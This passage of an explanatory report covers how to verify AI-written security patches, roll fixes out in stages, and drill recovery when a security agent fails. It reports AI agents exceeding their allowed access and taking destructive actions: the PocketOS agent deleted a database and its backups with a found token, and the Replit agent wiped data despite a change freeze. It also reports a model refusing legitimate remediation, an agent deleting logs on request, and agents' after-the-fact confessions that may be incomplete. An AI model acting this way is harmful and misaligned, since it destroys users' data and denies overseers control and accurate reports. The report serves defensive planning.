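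Reviewers and maintainers also miss things. Shen and colleagues audited the official fixes for their tasks by hand, found that some changes labelled as security fixes hadn't removed the root cause, and dropped those tasks. A team that judges patches against an official fix should first check that the fix itself removes the vulnerability.

There may be far too many patches for people to review each one carefully. In CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, Tim Jarrett of Veracode, a company that sells code-security testing, suggests that an automated tool review each patch first so that people can concentrate on cases where something still seems wrong. He prefers that this be a different tool from the one that wrote the patch. Two models can still miss the same flaw, so a person should review some of the patches that both tools accept.

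### A test on six recent vulnerabilities

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a much less encouraging result. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in software such as Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. Developers had disclosed all six between late March and mid-May, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. Each official fix involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

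The researchers varied how freely the models could work and what they were told. Three working modes, nine prompts and 20 repeats gave 540 patches per flaw for each model, or 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. The remaining 6,080 divided as follows, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*:

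| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Complete fix, behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Complete fix, but with unwanted changes in behaviour | 20.1% |
| At least one exploit path left open | 49.3% |
| Old flaw fixed, new one added | 2.3% |
| Old flaw left open and new one added | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were also fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous function without making the function safe. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often responded by disabling particular characters in the text, but an attacker may find text that avoids them. The proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

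#### Objections to the study

Critics told 1Password that its constraints had held the models back. The researchers had used default tool settings and cost limits, and some prompts deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the right fix. 1Password replied that it had been modelling conditions a developer might face. It accepted that the constraints may have limited what the tools could do, and said it would be useful to examine next whether stronger verification would change the results. It released the patches and the testing software, and updated the paper in October.

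The wrong guidance explains only a small part of the low score. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with carefully checked, correct guidance and fell to 15% with incorrect guidance. The objection about tool settings is harder to dismiss, because an average attempt cost under $3 and a company fixing a serious vulnerability would spend more. CyberScoop also notes that the study left out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. PatchBench included that model, but its tasks and scoring were too different to show how the model would have performed in this study.

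The grading is a more serious problem. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes the paper at length, says the automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the graders caught 24 of the 248 patches that contained a known mistake. Their answer key was the maintainers' first official fix, which contained the same mistake.

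Some of these errors don't help the critics' case. Adding the 224 missed patches to the ones the graders caught raises the share that introduced a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. The post also says the graders passed many patches that only moved the Chrome flaw elsewhere in the code. So the true share of clean fixes could be below 26% under the study's conditions. The post's better point is that the study doesn't compare these patches with human fixes. On the two projects where it was possible to check, the maintainers' first fix was also defective.

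Several critics of the 1Password paper had interests of their own. The security company Trail of Bits, which called the paper misleading, works with OpenAI on a project to patch open-source software (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026), and the paper had criticised two of that project's patches. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026), Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, lists the paper's arithmetic mistakes and missing references to earlier research, and asks for a correction or retraction.

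The percentages are also less precise than the large number of patches suggests, because the patches cover only six flaws and the results varied greatly from one flaw to another. By the earlier formula for similar cases, a correlation of just 0.1 between patches for the same flaw would make the 6,080 patches equivalent to about 60 independent ones. The study is decent evidence that two good models, working at low cost on difficult flaws, often produced patches that weren't safe to install. A company can't use it to predict how often an agent will fail on the company's own bugs, most of which are simpler.

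### Weaknesses that a patch adds

A patch can pass every test and still introduce a new weakness, because tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. For example, a patch might fix the vulnerability in the payroll server but also write employees' bank details to a log that the whole IT department can read. The exploit would fail, payroll would still run, and a fuzzer would find nothing.

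Larger patches are more likely to introduce new weaknesses. *Are LLM Patches Secure* examined patches that a language model and three agent systems had written for ordinary bug reports, and found new weaknesses more often in those that touched more files and lines. A team can ask the agent for the smallest change that removes the cause, scan the changed code with a security tool, and have a person review any unusually large patch. The smallest change isn't always the best one, as the mruby patch showed, so the reviewer should determine the cause before asking for a shorter patch.

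An attacker might also try to add a weakness through a bug report. Many reports come from strangers, and a report can include a suggested fix that closes a real hole while opening another. The drop to 15% in 1Password's test suggests that confident advice about what to change easily misleads models. Testers should therefore include a few reports with harmful suggestions and count it as a failure if one of those suggestions reaches the patch, even when every test passes. The agent that writes patches also shouldn't have the authority to approve them or to change the tests used to check them.

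## Checking that a fix holds in running systems

Suppose the agent's patch for the payroll application is correct and a developer has approved it. The flaw remains on every server that still runs the old version. The company has four running payroll servers, a fifth that stays off until one of them fails, and an image (a saved copy of a server) from which its cloud software builds new ones. If the agent updates only the four running servers and closes the ticket, the flaw returns when someone starts the fifth server or the cloud software builds another from the old image. The four updated servers may also still be vulnerable, because a running program keeps the old code in memory until it restarts.

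Organisations make this kind of mistake with well-documented products too. In September 2025, CISA (2025) ordered US federal agencies to look for break-ins on their Cisco firewalls, where attackers were exploiting two flaws. Seven weeks later, CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that multiple organisations believed they had installed the updates but were still running versions older than the minimum safe one. According to Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed*, agencies had reported some devices to CISA as "patched" while attackers were exploiting the versions those devices ran.

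### Releasing a fix in stages

An update can also reach every machine and break them all. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. About 8.5 million of them crashed, under 1% of all Windows devices, and hospitals and airlines lost services, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported. The update was meant to help detect new attack techniques, and a security agent might one day send out similar urgent changes by itself.

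CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the crash. Falcon compares activity on each computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out in small files. In February 2024 the company added a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values for the comparison. The tests didn't catch this because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The first several updates sent to customers also used a wildcard there. On 19 July, one new pattern required a specific value in that field. The software read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed.

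CrowdStrike's checking program passed the new patterns before release because it was also written for 21 values and could not detect that one was missing. The company had run a test pattern of this type on real operating systems, but it did not run each later pattern the same way, and it did not release the update in stages. Trying the update on a handful of computers first would very probably have revealed the fault.

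CrowdStrike then changed its software to check the length of the list before reading from it, and its tests now put a specific value in every field. The company also tests each new pattern before release. It sends the pattern first to a few machines and then to successively larger groups, waiting between groups to collect data, and can reverse the update if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where they receive these updates, and CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code.

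#### Choosing the first machines

New Zealand's cyber security agency advises organisations to fix whole classes of vulnerability rather than single cases. If the agent follows this advice by searching other computers for the faulty component behind the payroll flaw, and finds it on 2,000 of them, the team has to choose which to update first.

An update that crashes every computer fails on the first one. If an update breaks only the 1% of computers that have an unusual printer driver, a random first group of 50 has about a 39% chance of including one of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires 299 machines, which is also the number of error-free cases needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%. A team can improve on random selection by picking machines that cover every operating system version, hardware model and department.

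Before the rollout, the team should write down the conditions that will stop it, and software outside the agent should enforce them. For payroll, the conditions might be a server that fails to restart, a rise in failed sign-ins, or a test payroll run that gives a different total. A crashed machine sends no error messages, so the software also has to treat a machine that stops reporting as a failure.

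Automatic reversal has limits. Going back to the old version brings back the vulnerability, so the team needs another way to block the attack in the meantime. If the update converted the payroll database to a new format, the old version may not be able to read it. Reversal also depends on the computer starting up. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, and its faulty update sent many computers into a loop of crashing and restarting, which can leave too little time to fetch a correction. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon's Windows sensors were back online. A team should practise reversing an update on a machine that won't start.

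#### How long to wait between groups

Each pause leaves the remaining machines exposed. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that the update is badly faulty, the fault would show up in the first group 90% of the time, and a company-wide outage would do 1,000 units of harm. Pausing after the first group then prevents 9 units of harm on average. If a break-in would do 500 units of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each hour, each hour of waiting adds 0.5 units of expected harm, so a pause of up to 18 hours is worthwhile.

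If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the hourly chance is 2%, the limit falls to 54 minutes. That is still long enough to catch an update that crashes computers immediately, but not one that breaks the monthly payroll run. To gain time to catch the payroll problem, the team can close the vulnerable page to outsiders until the rollout finishes.

### Checking the machines after the update

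| Check | What a pass looks like for payroll | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Separate sources agree on which servers and images contain the application | A copy missing from every source |
| Version | The running program reports the fixed version or a later one | A backdoor that an intruder left earlier |
| Configuration | The settings the fix depends on are in force | A setting that changes next week |
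| Retest | The original attack fails from where the attacker stood | Another route to the same flaw |
| Service | A test payroll run gives the right totals | A job that runs only at year end |
| Monitoring | An alert fires if the attack's effects appear | An attack with different effects |
| Second check | All of the above still hold after a rebuild | Changes after that date |

The percentage of machines updated means little without a reliable inventory. A team can estimate how many machines it has missed by comparing two lists made in different ways. Suppose the agent lists 100 computers with the faulty component, a network scan lists 90, and 80 are on both lists. Together the lists contain 110 computers. If the two methods miss machines independently, the best estimate of the total is 100 × 90 / 80, or about 112, so two or three are probably on neither list. The real total is likely to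 be higher, because both methods tend to miss laptops that are switched off.

Configuration checks matter because a product's settings can change as a side effect of another action. The firewall maker Fortinet offers single sign-on through its cloud service, which lets administrators use one account for several devices. The feature is off on new devices, but registering a device from its own control screen turns it on unless the administrator unticks a box, according to Fortinet's *Administrative FortiCloud SSO authentication bypass*. A team that assumed the feature was still off could have been wrong about every device it had registered that way.

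#### Repeating the original attack safely

A safe retest follows the attacker's steps but ends harmlessly, for example by writing a marker to a log instead of opening a remote connection. As with a PoC, the tester should first confirm that the retest still works on an isolated copy of the unpatched server, in case an expired test password or a new firewall rule is blocking it. The tester should then run it against an isolated copy of the patched server, and only then against the live servers, from the same part of the network the intruder used.

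Some attacks can't be made harmless. For example, one that corrupts memory may crash a payroll server even if the tester intends no damage. To check fixes for flaws like this, the team can run the attack on a copy built from the live server's current image, and check only the version and configuration of the live machines.

The service owner has to agree to the test and its timing. The tester should leave security alerts on, because a retest can also reveal whether anyone would notice a real attack.

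#### Looking again later

The date of the second check should depend on what could undo the fix. For the payroll servers, the check should come after the next restart, the next server built from the image, and the next monthly payroll. A check three days after the update would come before most of these events, but one after six weeks would probably cover them all, as long as someone deliberately starts the standby server and builds a new one from the image.

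Logs can provide better evidence that a patch works than an absence of alerts. If they show that an outsider tried the old attack and the patched server rejected it, that attempt serves as a retest the team didn't have to run. A month without alerts is weak evidence if nobody tried the attack during that time.

### When attackers find another way in

In December 2025, Fortinet fixed two flaws that let attackers get past its single sign-on with forged login messages. The next month, attackers were logging in again, including to some devices that had the latest software. SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Confirms FortiCloud SSO Exploitation Against Patched Devices* quotes the company as saying that this "suggested a new attack path".

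The new flaw let anyone with a Fortinet cloud account and a registered device log in to other customers' devices, if those devices had the feature switched on. The attackers downloaded each firewall's configuration and added an administrator account so they could return. Fortinet locked two malicious cloud accounts on 22 January and switched off the feature in its cloud on 26 January. It restored the feature a day later, but only for devices with fixed software.

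The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre (2026) called this a bypass of the December patches, while Rapid7, a security company, lists it as a separate vulnerability. Either way, if a customer had retested with December's forged messages, the attack would probably have failed, but the firewall would still have been open.

Microsoft's SharePoint, which companies use to share documents, provides a clearer example of a bypassed patch. According to Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025), a blog post from a security company, Microsoft patched two flaws on 8 July 2025, and by 18 July attackers were reaching the same faulty logic by other paths. Netlas recommends testing all related interfaces after a patch, including those the vendor's notice doesn't mention. Such testing might have caught the SharePoint bypass, but it is much less realistic for Fortinet's flaw, which depended partly on Fortinet's own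 cloud service.

Monitoring for the effects of an attack can detect it even when nobody knows how the attacker got in. In the Fortinet case, the signs were a downloaded configuration file and a new administrator account. Fortinet published a list of account names the attackers had used, such as "backup" and "itadmin", but the names kept changing, so it advised customers to review every administrator account. An agent could compare the accounts on each firewall with an approved list every hour. A person would have to maintain that list, because an intruder who could edit it could approve the new account.

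### Systems that an intruder has already entered

In the phishing case, patching the payroll server doesn't remove the scheduled task that lets the intruder back in or reset any passwords he copied. If one of those passwords belongs to an administrator, he can sign in to the patched server without exploiting a vulnerability.

The Cisco firewalls show how long a compromise can outlast a patch. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and the UK's NCSC published an analysis of Firestarter, a backdoor for these devices. At one US federal agency, attackers installed it before the agency applied Cisco's September 2025 patches, CyberScoop reports. The backdoor survived the patching, and in March 2026 the attackers used it to reinstall another tool that had earlier given them access to configurations, credentials and encryption keys. A version check would not have found the backdoor, which sits in the operating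 system underneath the firewall software.

Cisco published a test that looks for a process with a particular name, but warned that the name could change and that a legitimate process with that name sometimes gets stuck. The backdoor survives a restart by command, and pulling out the power cord removes it but can corrupt the disk. Cisco recommends reimaging the device, which means wiping it and reinstalling its software. After a confirmed break-in, it also advises customers to distrust the whole configuration and replace all passwords, certificates and keys.

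Upgrading removes some of what intruders leave behind. CISA's *Fortinet Releases Advisory on New Post-Exploitation Technique for Known Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a file that intruders had left on Fortinet firewalls, which could let them keep reading the device's files. Newer versions of the software deleted it. The team therefore has to find out what an upgrade removes, and if it can't find out, reimaging the device is safer.

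The order of the work matters too. CISA's September directive gave agencies until the end of the next day to send in copies of the firewalls' memory for analysis. An agent told to restore service quickly might wipe a device first and destroy the only record of what the intruder did, so the workflow should block reimaging until someone has saved the evidence. Another common mistake is replacing passwords before removing the intruder, who may copy the new ones.

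#### How well AI models plan a clean-up

*SecRespond*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested how well 23 AI models could report on an intrusion and plan its remediation. The researchers attacked 10 cloud servers, saved each one's disk, and gave the models the disks along with a security product's findings. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had triggered alerts. On one server, the attacker added a login key, a scheduled task, a script that ran at each login and another that ran at startup, but the two alerts covered only the attacker's remote connection.

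The researchers divided the work into 280 checkpoints. At each one, a model could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, giving evidence for it and identifying its cause) and up to two for planning (proposing the right fix and making it complete). Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, an average of 72.4%. No model fully detected and remediated the attack on any server.

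Claude Opus 4.7's score covers only nine servers because the model refused every attempt at the tenth. Scoring the tenth as zero would lower its average to about 65% and move the model from first place to seventh, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 68%. A security team would be right to score it that way, since a refusal leaves the server compromised.

Every model was better at finding problems than at planning the repair. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, with 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. Their plans usually started correctly, with stopping a malicious process or deleting a file, but often omitted replacing leaked passwords or blocking the intruder's outgoing connection. The models rarely proposed checking that the fixes had worked or that normal services still ran.

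The models were worse at detecting persistence mechanisms, scoring 58.8% on average, than at detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, where they averaged 75.4%. A conventional disk scanner detected only 2.1% of persistence mechanisms. Adding a general written procedure for investigating and cleaning a server raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence mechanisms from 68% to 88%, and its planning score for them from 49% to 75%. But the procedure lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 11 or 12 points on two servers, perhaps because the model stopped looking once it reached the end of the procedure.

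Three of the AI models tested also graded the answers. Their grades agreed closely with a human expert's on a sample of 60 checkpoints, so the grading is probably a smaller weakness than the fact that nobody carried out the plans. A plan can earn full marks and still contain a command that fails on the real server or stops payroll.

Average scores also overstate how well a clean-up worked, because an intruder needs only one remaining way back in. An agent with an independent 75% chance of removing each of four persistence mechanisms removes all four only 32% of the time.

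A team can test a fix by running the agent's plan on an isolated copy of a compromised server. The team should save a clean copy before staging the attack, as SecRespond did. After the agent finishes, the team restarts the server, moves its clock forward so that scheduled tasks run, and compares the result with the clean copy. The fix fails if anything the intruder added remains, or if a legitimate application, such as payroll, no longer starts.

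### Evidence of closure

Evidence of closure is a set of records that would let someone who did not do the work confirm that a security problem is gone. For the payroll server, the file might contain:

| Question | Record | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the fix reach every copy? | Two independent inventories, with the running version on each machine | System administrators |
| Does the attack fail? | Retest results on the old and the patched version | A tester who did not write the patch |
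| Is the intruder out? | Comparison with a clean copy, and a list of replaced passwords and keys | The incident handler |
| Does payroll still work? | Totals from a test run | The accounts department |
| Does the fix last? | The same checks after a restart and a rebuild | System administrators |

An agent can collect most of these records, but it shouldn't be the only judge of its own work. If it misses a payroll server and lists only four, it will patch four, check four and report complete success. CrowdStrike's checking program failed in much the same way, because it was built on the same wrong assumption as the new patterns, that the Falcon software supplied 21 values. A second AI model would miss the same server if it worked from the first one's list. The independent check needs its own source of information, such as the network scan or the cloud provider's bill.

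The ticket system can let the agent attach evidence and propose closure, but it should allow only the accountable person to close the ticket. If that person accepts a risk, such as running an old server that nobody can patch until spring, the ticket should record an accepted risk with an expiry date instead of a fix.

These checks take time that many organisations may not have. In 2026 the FCA reviewed how financial firms were using advanced AI to find and manage vulnerabilities, and firms said they were finding flaws faster than they could respond. The review lists validation, engineering staff, patch testing, emergency change controls and evidence of closure as possible bottlenecks. It summarises what firms told the regulator and sets no new rules. It also gives no figures for the delays, so each firm would have to measure where its own work is delayed.

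If an agent writes 40 patches a week and the testers can retest only 15, the backlog grows by 25 a week. Letting the agent close the rest itself would clear the queue, but it would still be uncertain whether those fixes worked. A better compromise is to automate version checks for every patch and have the testers retest only the flaws that outsiders can reach or attackers have already used, plus a random sample of the others.

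### Measures to track

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Machines confirmed as running the fix, divided by all affected machines | An incomplete inventory raises it |
| Fixes verified by retest | Fixes whose original attack failed in an independent retest, divided by all fixes | Testers may start with the easy ones |
| Reopened findings | Closed findings that someone had to reopen within 90 days, divided by all closed findings | It is zero if nobody looks again |
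| Time to verified closure | Days from approval of the patch to the last required record | Leaving out open tickets hides the slowest |

Suppose a team approves 100 patches in a quarter and has verified 60 by the end of it, with a median time to verification of three days. That median covers only the 60 verified patches, so about 30 of the 100 reached verified closure within three days, and 40 are still open. The team should report how many patches are still open, and for how long, alongside the median.

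The number of reopened findings is the hardest measure to interpret. It may rise when a team starts doing second checks, because those checks find old failures. If a manager punishes the increase, the team will soon do fewer checks. Retesting a random sample gives a fairer measure of how often fixes fail. If a team closes 200 findings, retests 40 chosen at random and finds that 2 attacks still work, the failure rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. The best estimate for the other 160 is 8 open flaws, but there could be as many as 26.

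The team should keep these figures separately for fixes by the agent and by people, and for each kind of fix. A failed retest should also count as an error in the agent's record for that action class, even weeks after the team has widened the agent's authority.

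## Exercising response and recovery when the tool fails

An agent with a good record can still fail while it holds the credentials for every payroll server. Staff then have to stop it, find out what it changed and repair the damage, perhaps while an intruder is still on the network. Many organisations in ISACA's survey didn't know how quickly they could do this, but they can find out by practising. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent.

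### From a discussion to a live test

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) separates exercises from tests. An exercise uses a simulated emergency to check a plan and the people who carry it out, while a test measures whether a system works in conditions as close to normal operation as possible. The guide was written long before AI agents, but its categories still apply.

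| Kind | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | A facilitator describes the failure and asks staff what they would do | Whether they agree on who may stop the agent | Whether the stop works |
| Functional exercise | Staff do their jobs in a simulation, such as revoking the agent's keys on a copy of the network | Whether they can follow the procedure, and how long it takes | Whether the live network matches the copy |
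| Test on a duplicate system | Administrators restore the payroll database to a spare server | Whether the backup is usable | Whether the restored server works with other live systems |
| Live test | Staff cut off the agent during normal work | Whether the stop works on that day's systems | How people would behave in a real attack, if they know it is a test |

It makes sense to start with a tabletop exercise, which needs only a room and a few hours. It is good at exposing disagreements, for example when the night shift and the IT manager each believe that the other has the authority to switch the agent off, but poor at exposing technical surprises. In the FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026), which summarises discussions in a programme of up to 140 financial firms, members said that tests on duplicate and live systems had revealed firewall dependencies and network settings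 that they might otherwise have found only in a real incident. Similarly, staff in a tabletop exercise might agree to revoke the agent's key from the administration console, and discover only in a more realistic exercise that the agent had just isolated the console's network.

### Four failures to rehearse

During an exercise the facilitator adds new events, called injects, to force decisions. These four scenarios cover the main ways a security agent can fail:

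| Scenario | Injects | Decisions | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent isolates the payroll servers | Salaries are due that afternoon. Staff reconnect a server and the agent isolates it again | Who may stop the agent, and which servers are safe to reconnect? | Salaries go out on time, and any infected server stays isolated |
| An attacker steers the agent | A second agent has acted on the first one's conclusions. Twenty minutes of logs are missing | Which recent verdicts can staff still trust? | Staff cut off both agents and reopen every alert they closed since the planted text arrived |
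| The agent is unavailable during an attack | The supplier can't say when service will return. The number of alerts triples | Which alerts will analysts investigate by hand, and which will they leave? | Analysts find and contain the attack within a set time |
| The agent destroys data | The newest backup contains some of the damage | Which backup should they restore, and who approves it? | Correct data is back within the time limits, from a copy the agent could not reach |

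The pass criteria in the first row depend on payday as well as on hours of downtime, because six hours without payroll may do no harm in the middle of the month but a great deal on the last Friday. The Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025), issued with the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, supports this approach. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025), the most mature firms set limits on the value and volume of business disrupted as well as on how long the disruption lasts. The practices come mainly from large, complex firms, but a smaller one can use the same idea.

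The second scenario, in which logs are missing, tests whether staff have evidence that the agent could not alter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

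The third scenario is probably the easiest to neglect, because the agent does nothing wrong. City AM's *FCA tightens cyber reporting rules as UK firms face rising risk* states that over 40% of the cyber incidents firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. A backup from the same supplier may not help. Jake's *Railway outage postmortem* (2026) explains that the cloud company Railway had spread its control systems across several data centres, but they all went offline in May 2026 when Google suspended its account. Even two security agents from different vendors may depend on the same AI model or cloud account.

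Suppliers are often reluctant to join exercises, and the FCA's member firms found it hard to agree on what each side should do. A team can still simulate an outage by blocking its own connection to the agent. It might then practise fallbacks such as switching to another supplier or working by hand, both of which *Bolstering resilience* (Aslam, 2025) lists among UK practices. Some participants in the Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test had not tested every available workaround for processing payments, according to Financial Institutions News.

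### The PocketOS deletion

The fourth scenario happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane (lifeof_jer on X), wrote in an X post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups with a single command to Railway, which hosted them. The deletion took nine seconds.

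Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call an old part of Railway's API. A user who deleted a storage volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through this API took effect immediately. Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything.

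Abdelwahab, giving the supplier's account, reports that Railway recovered the database and that the customer is running again "with all their data", although some early coverage suggested that months of data had been permanently lost. Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe* says the copy came from Railway's off-site disaster backups, and adds that PocketOS staff had meanwhile been rebuilding records from payment receipts and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours.

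Someone could have found the danger beforehand by testing whether the token could delete a test volume, or by trying to restore the database without using anything stored in its own volume. Practising the stop would not have saved the database, because nobody can stop an agent within nine seconds.

Railway now delays deletions made through the interface by 48 hours too, which would have limited the PocketOS case to a short outage. As with a mail quarantine, though, the delay helps only if someone notices within that time, and a deletion on Friday evening could go unnoticed until Monday morning.

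### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A backup protects data from an agent only if no credential the agent could obtain can delete it. That usually means keeping the backup in a separate account with its own administrators. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), written by two international committees for the companies that run payment and settlement systems, also describes storage where each record is written once and can't be changed or deleted before a fixed date. Even a system administrator can't make that date earlier. If the backup is encrypted, the agent must also be unable to delete the key, because the backup can't be read without it.

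CPMI-IOSCO points out that such storage doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the data. The saved copy might already contain the agent's mistakes, omit a settings file, or take two days to load. The only way to find out is to restore it. For payroll, an administrator could load a backup onto a spare server disconnected from the live network, run a test payroll, and compare the totals with the originals. The administrator should use only the instructions and passwords set aside for emergencies, since the usual password store may be down too.

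Aslam describes UK firms that go further and test whether they can rebuild a whole system, including the operating system and applications, from scratch in a clean environment. Some firms also identify their most critical data in advance and restore it first, because loading everything takes so long. A payroll department might need this month's salaries and bank details by the evening but could wait a week for the past ten years' payslips.

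### Stopping the agent and reversing its changes

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software, wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies even though its user had declared a freeze on changes, as Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported. A drill therefore has to use a stop that works whatever the model does. The steps might be:

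1. Stop the software that runs the agent, any helper agents it has started and any jobs it has scheduled.
2. Revoke its credentials, close its open sessions and replace every other key that it could have read.
3. Save the logs and the agent's stored memory.
4. List everything it changed, using records that it could not edit.
5. Decide which changes were wrong, and reverse those.

The second step covers other keys because, at PocketOS, disabling the agent's own account would not have disabled the token it found. Responders also have to stop the agent before making any repairs, or it may isolate a server again as soon as someone reconnects it.

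The agents at PocketOS and Replit both wrote confessions when their users questioned them. A team shouldn't use such a confession as its list of changes, because the model writes it after the event and can leave things out. The systems the agent acted on have their own logs, and comparing those systems with a copy saved earlier can reveal changes that no log recorded. The agent's logs help explain why it acted. CPMI-IOSCO suggests recording the agent's inputs, outputs, confidence and actions, the model version, and any time a person overrode the agent. To measure how well the team finds the agent's changes, a tester can make 20 changes on a duplicate network with the agent's credential and count how many the team finds.

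The team has to reverse the agent's changes in the right order. If the agent changed one firewall rule twice, undoing the first change and then the second leaves the rule as it was between the two changes, so the team has to undo the newest change first. Across different systems, the team should start with those that other systems depend on. For example, payroll staff can't sign in until the sign-in servers work, and the payroll application can't start without its database.

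Undoing everything the agent did would be a mistake if it was also responding to a real attack. In the phishing case, that would re-enable the stolen account and reconnect the intruder's server. Whoever is investigating the attack should therefore approve the list of actions before anyone reverses them.

A few changes can't be reversed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays the case of an AI assistant that removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list and couldn't put them back. An email to a customer can't be unsent either. The plan should specify who contacts the people affected by such changes.

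### A timed example

An organisation can judge its recovery against two limits it sets in advance. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and the work that depends on them becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point in time before a disruption to which the organisation must be able to restore its data. With an RPO of one hour, it can lose at most the last hour of data before the disruption.

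Suppose payroll has an RTO of two hours and an RPO of one hour. An agent cleaning up after the phishing attack mistakes genuine payroll files for the intruder's, and at 14:00 it starts deleting files and changing settings, which takes payroll down. A drill on a duplicate system might produce these invented times:

| Step | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 20 | 14:20 |
| Stop the agent and revoke its credentials | 10 | 14:30 |
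| List its changes | 90 | 16:00 |
| Restore service | 40 | 16:40 |

The total is 160 minutes, so the team misses the RTO by 40 minutes. It then needs more time to check the restored data before paying anyone. CPMI-IOSCO counts this separately as work recovery time. An organisation that forgets to include it will promise too early a return to service.

Listing the changes is the slowest step. The agent made 90 changes in half an hour, or three a minute, and the team took about a minute to check each one. To meet the RTO, the team has only 50 minutes for this step, enough to check about 50 changes. Even if the team restored payroll twice as fast, it would still miss the RTO by 20 minutes.

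That gives a limit on the agent's authority. Let *T* be the RTO, *d* the time needed to notice and stop the agent, *v* the time to restore service and *k* the time to check one change, all in minutes. If the agent makes *r* changes a minute until someone stops it, the team meets the RTO when

*r* ≤ (*T* − *d* − *v*) / (*kd*)

Here that is 50 / 30, or about 1.7 changes a minute, so software outside the agent should cap the agent at 100 changes an hour. If the team took 40 minutes to notice the problem instead of 20, the cap would fall to 36 an hour, because slower detection uses up the available time and gives the agent longer to make changes. If software could list and check each change in ten seconds, the cap could rise to 600 an hour.

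This kind of cap does not protect against a single command that deletes a whole database. If restoring the database takes three hours, recovery cannot meet a two-hour RTO however much other steps improve, so the agent should not have the authority to delete it.

The drill also has to check the RPO. If backups run at half past each hour, the last one before the failure was at 13:30, and restoring it loses 30 minutes of entries. But suppose the list of changes shows that the agent had already altered some employees' bank details at 13:10. The 13:30 backup contains the wrong details, and going back to 12:30 loses 90 minutes of entries, which misses the RPO. CPMI-IOSCO calls the last uncorrupted copy the "golden point", and it allows direct repairs to live data when the damage is limited. If the list of changes is complete, it may be better to restore the 13:30 backup and correct the bank details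 by hand.

The team could save time by loading a backup onto an isolated server while others are still listing the changes. CPMI-IOSCO recommends an isolated environment partly for this reason. Payroll would be ready at 16:00 at the earliest, which meets the RTO with no margin. If the list then showed that the backup was bad, the team would have to start loading another.

### Keeping the skill to work by hand

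An analyst who has spent a year approving an agent's investigations has had little practice investigating, and new staff may never have done an investigation themselves. NIST advises that handlers should still be able to choose containment actions by hand, but this is little use if nobody remembers how. CPMI-IOSCO advises payment companies to test their manual processes regularly and train staff in them.

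The work may also be too much for the remaining staff. Suppose an agent handles 400 alerts a day, and each would take an analyst 15 minutes by hand, as one of the university analysts estimated. That is 100 hours of work a day, but five analysts on eight-hour shifts can do only 40 hours, or 160 alerts. The plan therefore has to specify which 240 alerts they will leave unhandled.

A team can measure how much skill its analysts lose by timing and scoring them on a set of old incidents before it deploys the agent, then repeating the test every quarter with the agent switched off. It can slow the loss by having each analyst work without the agent one day in twenty, but this gives up about 5% of the time the agent saves, which managers may find hard to defend in a busy month.

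### Outages, surprises and stale results

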